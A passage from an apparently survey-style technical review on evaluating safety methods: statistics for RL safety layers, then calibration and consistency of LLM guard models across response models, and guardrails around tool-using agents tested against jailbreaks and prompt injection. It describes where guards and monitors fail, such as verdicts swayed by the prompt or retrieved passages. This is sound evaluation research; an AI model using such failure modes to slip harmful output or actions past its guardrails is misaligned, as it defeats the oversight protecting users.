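The IQM excludes extreme results by design. This is useful for returns, but it can hide the failures a safety test should reveal. Suppose eight runs have 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 90 violations. The mean is 12 and the IQM is 1. A reader who saw only the IQM would not know that one of the eight policies was dangerous.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which keep such runs visible. A profile shows the share of runs that score above each possible threshold $\tau$:

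$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau].$$

Here $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on task $m$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If $x$ counts violations, lower curves are better. In the example, the profile is 62.5% at $\tau = 0$ because five of the eight runs had a violation. It is still 12.5% at $\tau = 50$ because one run had 90 violations.

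The conditional value at risk (CVaR) summarizes the tail in one number by averaging the worst share of runs. In this example, the CVaR for the worst quarter is $(2 + 90)/2 = 46$. WCSAC applies the same idea to the worst episodes during training.

Estimating tail measures takes more runs than estimating averages. Ten runs have only about a 40% chance of including one from the worst 5%, since $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. With so few runs, listing every result is most informative, and it lets readers calculate whatever measure they need. Agarwal and colleagues urge researchers to publish all individual runs.

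*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still presents the interquartile mean (IQM) and the stratified bootstrap as the tools for comparing algorithms. They suit the return of a shielded agent. Reports of its violations also need the mean, the worst run and the performance profile, because the IQM alone could make an unreliable layer look safe.

A trained policy can also behave differently from one episode to the next. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained A2C, PPO and a related algorithm on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then played 100 games with every trained agent. On Breakout, PPO averaged 209.3 points with a standard error of only 3.2, yet its scores covered almost the full range possible in the first level. On Q\*bert, A2C's scores formed two clusters, and its average of about 2,425 was among its least common scores. The small standard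 errors mean that the averages were estimated precisely, but they don't show that the agents performed consistently.

Clary and colleagues point out that playing more episodes is much cheaper than training more agents. But extra episodes remove only part of the uncertainty. With $N$ trained agents and $E$ test episodes each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{NE}.$$

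Running more episodes per agent reduces the second term but not the first. Ten agents with 100 episodes each provide 1,000 episodes but only ten training runs.

### More seeds do not replace more learners

The same reasoning applies to learners. Suppose researchers add a safety layer to five learners and train each with several seeds. The average number of violations per episode changes by −8, −7, −9, −6 and +1. The mean change is −5.8, so the layer helps on average, although it seems to make the fifth learner slightly worse.

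Two intervals describe this result. Let $\bar d$ be the mean change, $s$ the standard deviation of the changes and $K$ the number of learners. The confidence interval gives a range for the average effect over the whole population of learners:

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

The prediction interval gives a range for the effect on one new learner:

$$\bar d \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{K}}.$$

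With five learners, $s$ is 3.96 and $t$, from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, is 2.776.

| Interval | Calculation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval for the average effect | −5.8 ± 2.776 × 1.77 | −10.7 to −0.9 |
| Prediction interval for a new learner | −5.8 ± 2.776 × 4.34 | −17.9 to 6.3 |

The confidence interval lies entirely below zero, so the layer probably reduces violations on average. But someone who wants to use the layer with a sixth learner needs the prediction interval, which ranges from a large improvement to about six more violations per episode.

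Training with more seeds would hardly narrow this range. Let $\tau^2$ now stand for the variance of the layer's true effect between learners, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the measured effect for one seed. With $N$ seeds per learner, the variance of the mean change is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{KN}.$$

More seeds shrink only the second term. Suppose each of the five learners had ten seeds, with $\tau^2 = 14$ and $\sigma^2 = 17$, which gives the observed variance of $14 + 17/10 = 15.7$. The standard error of the mean change is then $\sqrt{15.7/5} \approx 1.77$. Increasing the seeds to 100 per learner would lower it only to 1.68 and take 500 runs, while testing 20 learners with ten seeds each would halve it to 0.89 with 200 runs. Testing more learners would also narrow the prediction interval by lowering $t$, but the real variation between learners limits how narrow it can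 get.

Both intervals assume that the five learners are a random sample from a normally distributed population, and neither assumption is convincing. Researchers choose learners because they are popular or because their software library includes them. Many learners are also closely related. For example, two of the five that Krasowski and colleagues averaged over were versions of PPO. It is also unclear what the population would be, since it would have to include algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

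The normal assumption also fits these numbers poorly. Four of the changes lie between −9 and −6. If a researcher had tested only those four learners, the prediction interval for the next one would have been about −12.1 to −2.9, and the fifth change, +1, falls well outside it. Perhaps the layer helps one kind of learner and not another. In that case, the average of −5.8 describes neither kind well, and a better study would look for the property that separates them. The choice of recorded action was such a property for PPO.

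Using only the order of the results avoids assuming a normal distribution. If all six learners, including the new one, are equally likely to have the highest value, the new one has a one in six chance of exceeding +1. The chance that its value falls within the observed range, from −9 to +1, is only 67%. A study would need 39 learners to raise that chance to 95%. This still assumes that the new learner resembles the old ones as much as they resemble each other.

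The fifth result matters more than the average for a claim that a layer works with any learner. If that learner's own seeds show that the increase in violations is real, the layer does not reduce violations with every learner.

### What zero violations prove

When a layer performs perfectly, there is no variation from which to calculate a standard deviation. Researchers can instead ask how high the true rate of violations could be without making a perfect result implausible. If a share $p$ of all training runs would contain a violation, the chance that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

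$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the share of runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

If a safety layer doesn't fail in any of ten runs, it could still have a failure rate of about a quarter, which is the 95% upper confidence bound. For larger numbers of runs $n$ with no failures, this bound is approximately $3/n$.

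If five learners have ten clean runs each, pooling them gives 50 clean runs and a bound of about 6% on the violation rate. This bound applies to each learner only if all five share one rate. If the rates differ, it still applies to their average, but a single learner's rate could be much higher. For example, if one learner violated the constraint in 25% of its runs and the other four never did, the chance of seeing 50 clean runs would still be $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. The bound for each learner on its own remains 26%, and there is no bound for a sixth learner without further assumptions.

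The length of a run also matters, because the bound concerns whole runs. A clean run of 200,000 steps is better evidence than one of 1,000 steps. If ten policies each complete 100 clean test episodes, counting every episode as a separate trial would give a bound of 0.3%. But these 1,000 episodes provide little information about whether an eleventh training run would produce a dangerous policy.

These bounds matter less for a safety layer that has a proof, such as the verified filters of Krasowski and colleagues. Learned filters have no such proof, so the main evidence that they work is the number and variety of runs without a safety violation.

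### Three unfair comparisons

Adding seeds makes an average more precise, but it cannot correct a comparison that favours one side. Hamilton and colleagues found this when they tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning with the original code. They describe three practices that made the task easier for the safe method:

- **Easier starting positions.** The safe agents started from a narrower range of positions, while the ordinary agents had to learn to solve the task from everywhere.
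- **Learning after a disaster.** The ordinary agents had to continue after events from which no real system could recover, such as a crash. They then had to learn what to do after a crash as well as how to do the task. Hamilton and colleagues say that the episode should end instead.
- **Uneven tuning.** The researchers tuned the settings of their safe method but left the ordinary learner with standard ones.

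When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They do not name the studies or give figures, so readers cannot judge how common or large the problem was. They also criticise the many papers that show results from only one seed, because the researchers could have picked the best run.

Some later studies avoided these practices. Oh and colleagues ended an episode when their unfiltered learner violated the constraint. Walter and colleagues used settings tuned without a safeguard, which if anything favours the unprotected learner.

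Different implementations of the same algorithm can also make a test with several learners unfair. Henderson and colleagues compared three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network size and hyperparameters, and the average returns were 1,939, 834 and 205. If a study takes its shielded learner from one library and its unshielded learner from another, differences like these could easily outweigh the effect of the shield.

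### Learners and seeds in recent studies

In two recent papers, overlapping teams tested safety layers that they describe as suitable for many learners. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall built a shield that keeps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state below a chosen limit. The shield tracks how much risk the agent has left, because allowing the same small risk at every step could push the total past the limit. The shield must be given the environment's safety-relevant dynamics, but the proof of its guarantee makes no assumption about how the agent learns.

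The paper states that any reinforcement learning algorithm can solve the shielded task and names PPO and A2C as examples, but all its results with the shield are for PPO. Most results are averages over ten runs, though some additional experiments used three because of limited computing power. The shield kept PPO within the safety limit on every task, but it slowed learning slightly on most tasks and considerably on two where the agent had to cross a bridge over lava. It is unknown whether the shield would slow another algorithm as much.

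Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, dropped the requirement for known dynamics. Their shield gives the agent a budget for expected cost and uses a neural network, the critic, to predict how much cost an action will lead to. If the policy would exceed its budget, the shield mixes in a safer backup action. They prove that the expected cost stays below

$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

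where $x_0$ is the initial budget, $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of only 0.1 adds 20 to the bound, while the cost limits in the experiments were 5 and 10. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on an accurate critic. The critic learns from data that the agent collects, so a different learner could make it more or less accurate.

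The method does not require a particular learner, and the paper mentions PPO and A2C as options. The experiments use TD3 on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three seeds each. The paper reports "absolute safety" on four of these tasks, meaning that the cost stayed below the limit, though in two cases only after a few initial steps. Three successful runs per task are weak evidence for absolute safety. On one of the other two tasks, the cost exceeded the limit when the standard deviation was included.

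The compared methods also differ in more than the layer. Three of the five competing methods use on-policy learners related to PPO or TRPO. The other two add Lagrangian penalties to TD3, the learner the shield uses, so they provide the better comparison. Both were less safe than the shield on most of the tasks.

The next table lists these two papers alongside other recent studies of safety layers. It counts only the learners that the researchers combined with the layer, not those they used for comparison.

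| Study | Year | Learners with the layer | Training runs per set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Probabilistic Shielding*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | 2025 | PPO | 10, or 3 in extra experiments |
| *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | 2025 | TD3 | 3 |
| Oh and colleagues | 2025 | SAC | 5 |
| Markgraf and colleagues | 2025 | A2C, TD3 | 7 |
| Walter and colleagues | 2025 | PPO, SAC, SHAC | 10 |
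| Haroon and colleagues | 2026 | DQN, SAC, PPO | 3 for DQN, 1 for SAC |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | PPO | 3 |

None of these seven studies tested more than three learners, though they are not a random sample of the field. The 880 agents of Hamilton and colleagues came from only two learners. Four of the studies tested only one, so they provide no estimate of how much the layer's effect varies between learners.

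Results from two or three learners are a poor guide to the effect on a new one. With five learners, the 95% prediction interval extends about three standard deviations on each side of the mean. With three learners it extends about five, and with two it extends almost sixteen. Studies this small can show that a layer fails with a particular learner, as Haroon and colleagues did with PPO, but they can hardly support a general claim that it works.

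Part of the obstacle has been the work of connecting a safety layer to each learner. The software library by Pranger and Könighofer reduces this work by placing the shield in a wrapper around the environment, through an interface many learning libraries already support. The computationally intensive safety calculation runs once, before training, and researchers can reuse the stored result for every learner and seed.

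Researchers can also divide the same number of training runs among more learners, with fewer seeds each. In the invented example, 30 runs would give a standard error of about 2.3 for the average effect with three learners and ten seeds each, or 1.7 with six learners and five seeds each. Using three learners is better for finding out how the layer affects one particular learner, while using six is better for finding out whether the effect carries over to others.

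## Guard models that judge text from different language models

Some studies test a guardrail on text from eight or ten language models at once. The guardrail is a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and the models whose text it judges are called response models. Studies can cover this many because adding a response model only takes a new set of responses, while testing a safety layer with another learner takes a new set of training runs.

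### How a guard model works

Developers usually make a guard model by fine-tuning an existing language model on prompts and responses labeled for safety. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 guard models. Their training sets, where the size is public, range from 10,500 examples for Google's ShieldGemma to 2.8 million for Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard.

An input guard checks the user's prompt before the response model receives it. An output guard reads the prompt and the response together before the user sees the response. In either position, most guards generate a word such as "safe" or "unsafe" as their verdict. The guard's confidence comes from the scores $z$ that it assigns to the two words:

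$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}.$$

A system can use a guard's score to decide how to handle a piece of text. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes guards as routers that block some text automatically, let some through and leave the rest for further review. Routing works badly if the guard assigns high confidence to wrong judgments.

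A layer around a learner changes the learner's training data. A guard model normally does not, because the response model has finished training before the guard judges its output. Only the text that the guard reads changes from one response model to the next. But if developers use the guard's verdict as a reward in training, the response model can learn to produce text that passes the guard, and all the earlier questions about learning apply again.

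Without that feedback, the main question is how much harmful text the guard misses and how much harmless text it blocks while it is active. No proof covers these error rates, because "harmful" has no exact definition from which to calculate a safe set. The rates may depend on which language model wrote the text, much as a learned filter's error rates depend on what the learner proposes.

### F1 and calibration error

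Suppose a guard judges 1,000 responses, half of them harmful. It catches 450 of the 500 harmful responses and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 safe ones. Its recall, the share of harmful responses that it catches, is 450/500 = 0.90. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is also 450/500 = 0.90. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

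Here it is 0.90, or 90 on the percentage scale that most studies use.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares the guard's confidence with its accuracy. Researchers sort the $N$ verdicts into groups $B_m$ with similar confidence and calculate

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

If a guard gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 85% of them right, that group is off by 10 percentage points. If it gives another 20 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right, that group is off by 0. The ECE is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$ percentage points.

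### Nine guards and ten response models

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on responses from ten models. The responses came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, many disguised to get past a model's safety training. The table shows each guard's worst and best F1, with the response model in brackets, and the range of its calibration error.

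| Guard | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | ECE, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.4 (Llama 2) | 74.6 (Koala) | 10.5 to 49.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 70.0 (OpenChat) | 88.9 (Qwen) | 5.8 to 39.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0 (Llama 2) | 91.2 (Starling) | 17.1 to 36.5 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 31.2 (Llama 2) | 89.3 (Zephyr) | 22.2 to 40.8 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 33.3 (Llama 2) | 83.3 (Starling) | 17.4 to 36.3 |
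| HarmBench-Llama | 70.6 (Llama 2) | 100.0 (Qwen) | 6.4 to 26.7 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 80.0 (Llama 2) | 100.0 (Qwen) | 3.0 to 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 55.6 (Llama 2) | 92.6 (Zephyr) | 14.4 to 26.2 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 (Llama 2) | 94.5 (Zephyr) | 9.2 to 37.3 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that guards transfer poorly when trained on responses from a single model. The Aegis guards were trained on responses from Mistral, and the Llama Guard models on responses from internal versions of Llama. The two HarmBench guards and WildGuard were trained on responses from a wider range of models, and their F1 varied less.

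The table only partly supports this explanation. A guard trained on Llama's responses should do best on them, yet the original Llama Guard had its lowest F1 on responses from Llama 2. The Aegis guards did best on Zephyr and Starling, both descendants of Mistral, but so did three other guards. The HarmBench guards also had an advantage, because the test responses came from the validation set used to develop one of them. Wider training did not make calibration more even. WildGuard's calibration error varied by 28 points between response models, and MD-Judge's by 12.

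The samples are also small, with 33 to 69 responses from each model. Even a perfectly calibrated guard would seem miscalibrated on so few. For example, if four of its verdicts fall into a group with 80% confidence, the share that are correct can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and it will differ from 80% by about 16 points on average.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced each of 200 responses with a single space, which is harmless whatever the prompt. Llama Guard 3 gave these blank responses an average probability of being safe of 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones. This points to a more specific weakness, which is that the guard's verdict on a response depends heavily on the prompt. Such a guard should have most trouble with a response model that often refuses harmful requests, because a refusal is safe text after an unsafe prompt.

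Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, designed a guard that has to account for the response itself. It hides the response $x_R$ and measures how well a language model can reconstruct it from the prompt $x_P$ under each label:

$$\log p(x_R \mid x_P, \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x_R \mid x_P, \text{safe}).$$

If the difference is positive, the verdict is "unsafe". This guard had a calibration error of 8.8 points, compared with 13.8 for Qwen3Guard, a widely used guard from Alibaba. But good calibration on familiar benchmarks may not carry over to other inputs. Pham and colleagues found that every public guard they tested had an error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar type of input.

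### The same guard with half the F1

Eight of the nine guards in the table had their lowest F1 on Llama 2. These scores don't by themselves show that Llama 2's responses are unusually hard to judge, because F1 can fall when a smaller share of the responses is harmful, even if the guard's error rates stay the same. The guard from the first example catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On 1,000 responses, its F1 would be 0.90 if half were harmful but about 0.47 if only 5% were, because it would catch 45 harmful responses and wrongly flag 95 safe ones.

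| | Half harmful | 5% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses caught | 450 | 45 |
| Harmful responses missed | 50 | 5 |
| Safe responses wrongly flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

F1 drops by almost half because the guard now has many more safe responses to flag by mistake. Its error rates are the same, and users see 5 harmful responses instead of 50, so a safer system may have a lower F1.

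These numbers are realistic. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the guard PolyGuard-8B missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones. Its F1 was 91 on a test set where 57% of prompts were unsafe, but with the same error rates it would be about 50 if only 5% were. Real traffic is closer to 5%. *TWGuard* (2026) reports an unsafe share of 7.2% in real-world data from Taiwan. For this reason, *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service, reports precision on balanced test sets and at assumed harmful shares of 1%, 5% and 10%.

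Calibration error also depends on the share of responses that are harmful. Suppose a guard that rarely flags anything catches 70% of harmful responses, wrongly flags 5% of safe ones and assigns 95% confidence to every verdict. With half the responses harmful, its F1 is 0.80, its accuracy is 82.5% and its calibration error is 12.5 points. With 5% harmful, its F1 falls to 0.53, but its accuracy rises to about 94% and its calibration error shrinks to about 1 point. A guard that flags too readily would instead become less accurate as the harmful share fell, because most of its mistakes would be on safe responses.

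Both patterns appear in the Llama 2 results. The original Llama Guard had its lowest F1 on these responses but also its lowest calibration error. Aegis-Guard Defensive, which tends to predict "unsafe" even when the input is blank, had its lowest F1 and its highest calibration error. One would expect these results if Llama 2 refused most of the requests. Liu and colleagues report how many responses came from each model but not how many were harmful, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

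### When guards disagree about which model is harder

There is a way to look for a real difference even when the harmful share is unknown. Let $r$ be the guard's recall, $f$ the share of safe responses it wrongly flags, and $p$ the harmful share. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f\,\dfrac{1-p}{p}}.$$

If a guard's $r$ and $f$ stay fixed, its F1 never falls as the harmful share $p$ rises. If response models differed only in $p$, every guard's F1 scores would therefore rank them in the same order. When two guards' scores rank a pair of response models in opposite orders, either at least one guard's error rates changed between the two models or the reversal is due to chance.

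In the 2024 results, guard models ranked differently depending on which language model wrote the responses. Llama Guard 2 scored 88.9 on Qwen and 78.4 on Zephyr, while Aegis-Guard Defensive scored 66.7 on Qwen and 89.3 on Zephyr. But these scores come from 62 and 33 responses, so a few verdicts could account for much of the difference.

In a larger and more recent test, Wu and colleagues collected 5,000 responses from Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and a version of each that had been edited to stop it refusing. The table shows F1 on the final responses for seven of their 18 guards.

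| Guard | Qwen3 responses | Gemma 4 responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 62.0 | 51.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 66.6 | 58.1 | 8.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 86.7 | 85.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.7 | 83.6 | 0.1 |
| WildGuard | 69.0 | 71.5 | −2.5 |
| NemotronGuard | 79.0 | 84.0 | −5.0 |
| Llama Guard | 31.1 | 40.9 | −9.8 |

ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 wrongly flag a lot of safe text, so they could have done better on the Qwen3 responses if more of those responses were harmful. That would not explain why WildGuard, NemotronGuard and the original Llama Guard did worse on the Qwen3 responses. These three guards mostly err by missing harmful text, and they probably missed less of it in the Gemma 4 responses. The guards' error rates therefore seem to depend on the response model or something that varies with it.

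The two sets of responses may come from different prompts. Four models answering 1,993 prompts would give 7,972 responses, but Wu and colleagues dropped almost 3,000 because the reasoning or the final answer was missing. If one model family gave incomplete responses more often on certain kinds of prompt, the two sets contain different requests. The safety labels could also introduce bias, since they come mainly from a majority vote of three language models, one of them from the Qwen family.

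The five guards with the highest overall F1 on final responses each had scores that differed by less than 2 points between the two families. Choosing a strong guard seems to remove most of the problem, at least for these two families of small models.

### A test with equal shares

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) controls for the share of responses that are harmful. The researchers collected responses from Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and two sizes of Gemma 3, and people rated 6,642 of them. The researchers selected 2,746 of the rated responses so that half were harmful in every combination of response model and attack method. They then measured the accuracy of four automated judges, including Llama Guard 3 and an Aegis guard.

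Accuracy still varied with the response model. On undisguised requests, the HarmBench judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for the larger Gemma model. Each model had equal shares of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would give 50%, and a different harmful share cannot explain the gap. Chance might explain it, because the 20 combinations of model and attack average about 137 responses each, and with samples of that size a 13-point gap is only about two standard errors. The gap is also one example picked from many.

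Changing the threshold for flagging a response did not solve the problem. The researchers used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This measure doesn't depend on the threshold or on the share of responses that are harmful. For one judge, JailJudge, scoring responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the area ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attack methods, where 0.5 is chance.

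These figures make guards look worse than they are in ordinary use. StrongREJECT, another automated judge, had already flagged every response in the study as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 as harmful, so the harmless ones were all responses that StrongREJECT had misclassified. The raters also counted a response as harmful if it tried to comply, even when its instructions would not work. A judge that applies a different standard will disagree with the raters most often on models that comply incompetently, which may be why responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

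### Verdicts that change with retrieved documents

Another way to avoid the problem with F1 is to test whether a guard gives consistent verdicts. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, did this for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a document collection and adds the results to the user's prompt. They took 6,795 harmful queries, added five Wikipedia passages to each and collected responses from eight language models. Each output guard then judged every response twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and the passages. The two verdicts should have matched because the response was the same.

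The flip rate, or the share of verdicts that changed, ranged from about 5% to 15% across the five output guards and averaged 8.4%. She et al. checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least consistent of the five as an input guard, with 24% of its verdicts changing, but the most consistent of the three Llama Guard models as an output guard.

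The effect of the response model depended on the guard. Responses from gemma-7b-it produced the fewest changed verdicts for Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, but the most for GPT-oss-20B, a general-purpose model that the researchers had instructed to act as a guard. Clearer responses from gemma-7b-it would not explain this interaction on their own, because they would lead to few changed verdicts with every guard. An average over the guards would hide these opposite effects.

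Chance is unlikely to explain the differences in flip rate between models. The study includes 54,179 of the 54,360 possible responses, so the eight models answered almost exactly the same queries. With nearly 6,800 responses per model, the standard error of a flip rate near 8% is about 0.3 percentage points.

The share of harmful responses could still be responsible in a different way. Flip rates can be measured without safety labels, but a guard may be less consistent on harmful responses than on safe ones, or the reverse. Suppose guard A changes 12% of its verdicts on harmful responses and 2% on safe ones, while guard B changes 2% on harmful responses and 12% on safe ones.

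| Response model | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of responses harmful | 3% | 11% |
| 50% of responses harmful | 7% | 7% |

The more cautious response model has the lower flip rate with guard A and the higher one with guard B, although neither guard reacts to its writing style. Unlike a reversal in F1, a reversal in flip rates can therefore come from the share of harmful responses alone. An engineer choosing a guard for gemma-7b-it would face the same interaction whatever its cause, but the remedy would differ. The guard needs training on more varied responses if the cause is style, or more consistency on one kind of response, safe or harmful, if the cause is the harmful share. She and colleagues leave the cause as an open problem. Separate flip rates for safe and harmful responses would help to identify it, but they require safety labels for far more than the 150 changed verdicts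 the team checked.

All the response models in these four comparisons have openly available weights. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models because companies update them without notice and often suspended accounts that submitted harmful requests for judging. The claim that a guard works with any model has therefore had the least public testing on the models that most people use.

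## Guardrails around agents driven by different language models

An agent that runs on a language model can write text and call tools, which are programs that search a database, send an email or change a setting. It chooses its next step based on what the tools return. A guardrail around such an agent has to judge its actions as well as its text. Guard models already score differently depending on which model wrote a response, and an agent's model also determines which tools it calls, in what order and in what format.

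### Where a guardrail can step in

Suppose a company's agent looks up department statistics and emails a summary to a manager. A guardrail could:

- check the user's request before the agent starts work
- remove risky tools from the list the agent can choose from
- check each tool call before it runs, including the address on the email
- check what a tool returns, in case a database entry contains an attacker's instructions
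- review the trajectory, meaning all the steps so far, for harm that no single step reveals

When the guardrail finds a problem, it can block the step, ask a person to confirm it, or send the agent feedback so it can try something else.

The earlier a guardrail acts, the less the agent's model can affect it. A guardrail that checks requests gets the same text whichever model the agent uses, but tool calls and trajectories are output from that model.

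The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their harmful goal. Task completion is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finishes, and the false blocking rate is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail stops. The attack success rate means little without the other two, because a guardrail that blocked everything would reduce attack success to zero.

A guardrail can also seem to favour one agent model because of how its effect is measured. If it stops 70% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the attack success rate falls from 50% to 15% with a weak agent and from 10% to 3% with a strong one. The proportional reduction is the same, but the rate falls by 35 percentage points with the weak agent and by 7 with the strong one.

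### Three tests side by side

Three studies tested guardrails with more than one agent model and reached different conclusions. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used office agents that handle email, calendars and customer service. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used agents that ran a simulated nuclear control room while attackers sent them misleading messages. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated household robot.

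| | Office agents | Control room | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent models tested with guardrails | 6 | 2 in the main test | 2 |
| Guardrails | One, with three checks | One stack of ten layers | Twelve configurations of six guardrails |
| Sample for each agent model | 580 scenarios | 72 attack sessions in each of eight settings | 300 unsafe instructions under five kinds of attack, 300 safe ones |
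| Main measure | Correct actions and answer | Attack success | Harm, false blocking, completion and speed |
| Main result | Gains with all six models | Less attack success with one model, slightly more with the other | The same ranking with both models |

### Gains with every agent model

Naik and colleagues built a guardrail that checks each proposed tool call before it runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the call's arguments are valid, whether the agent has skipped a tool it needs, and whether the call is redundant. If a check fails, the agent receives feedback and can retry up to twice. After that, the guardrail blocks the call and alerts a person. The researchers compared the guardrail with adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt. These are the results for four of the six models, in percentage points.

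| Agent model | Score with no defence | Gain from instructions | Gain from guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | +0.4 | +5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3 | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 70.8 | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2 | +5.5 | +7.7 |

The instructions had almost no effect on the three strongest models. Naik and colleagues suggest that these models already behave this way without the instructions. The guardrail worked better than the instructions with all six models.

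With Claude Opus 4.5, the guardrail turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and 2 of 429 successes into failures. Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain this, because it would have turned more successes into failures. The evidence for the smallest gains is weaker. A gain of 2.8 points is about 16 scenarios, and the 95% margin of error for two separate samples of 580 would be about 5 points. But all six changes were positive, which would happen one time in 64 if gains and losses were equally likely.

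The scores measure correctness more than resistance to attack. Only 182 of the 580 scenarios contain a disturbance, and many of those are ordinary faults such as error messages or missing data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, ran the guardrail and judged the results, so its feedback may have steered agents towards behaviour it would later mark as correct. Human reviewers agreed with the judge in 56 of 60 cases, but this does not rule out this bias.

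Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, provide better evidence about attacks. They ran their guardrail's model-based checks on Google's Gemma 4 throughout and varied the agents' model among GPT-5.6 Terra, Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3. Across six benchmarks with 6,615 attacks, the guardrail lowered attack success with all three agent models. The table shows percentages without and with the guardrail.

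| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Terra | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | 24.0 → 11.0 | 40.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 26.6 |
| AgentLeak | 23.1 → 5.0 | 24.9 → 3.8 | 42.8 → 17.0 |
| ASB | 44.6 → 13.2 | 43.4 → 11.9 | 70.8 → 13.8 |
| OmniLeak | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 16.3 → 0.1 |
| OverThink | 34.5 → 0.0 | 36.6 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| TAMAS | 7.6 → 2.5 | 15.2 → 5.6 | 33.2 → 8.5 |
| Overall | 27.1 → 4.8 | 30.6 → 4.2 | 30.9 → 8.8 |

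The overall figures have margins of error of about one point or less. They correspond to reductions of 82%, 86% and 72%. Grok's reduction is the smallest because of OverThink, which measures whether an attack makes the agent reason far more than necessary. OverThink accounts for 35% of the attacks, and none of them worked on Grok even without the guardrail. When OverThink is excluded, the three reductions are 68%, 76% and 71%. Grok remains the riskiest of the three, with about 14% of the other attacks still succeeding with the guardrail, compared with 7% for GPT and 6% for Muse-Glimmer.

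Task completion fell by 1.6 points with GPT, 0.5 with Muse-Glimmer and 0.6 with Grok. An AI coding tool wrote the guardrail's policies for each benchmark from that benchmark's documentation and some sample cases, so the results show that the guardrail works with several agent models, but only in applications where it has a tailored policy.

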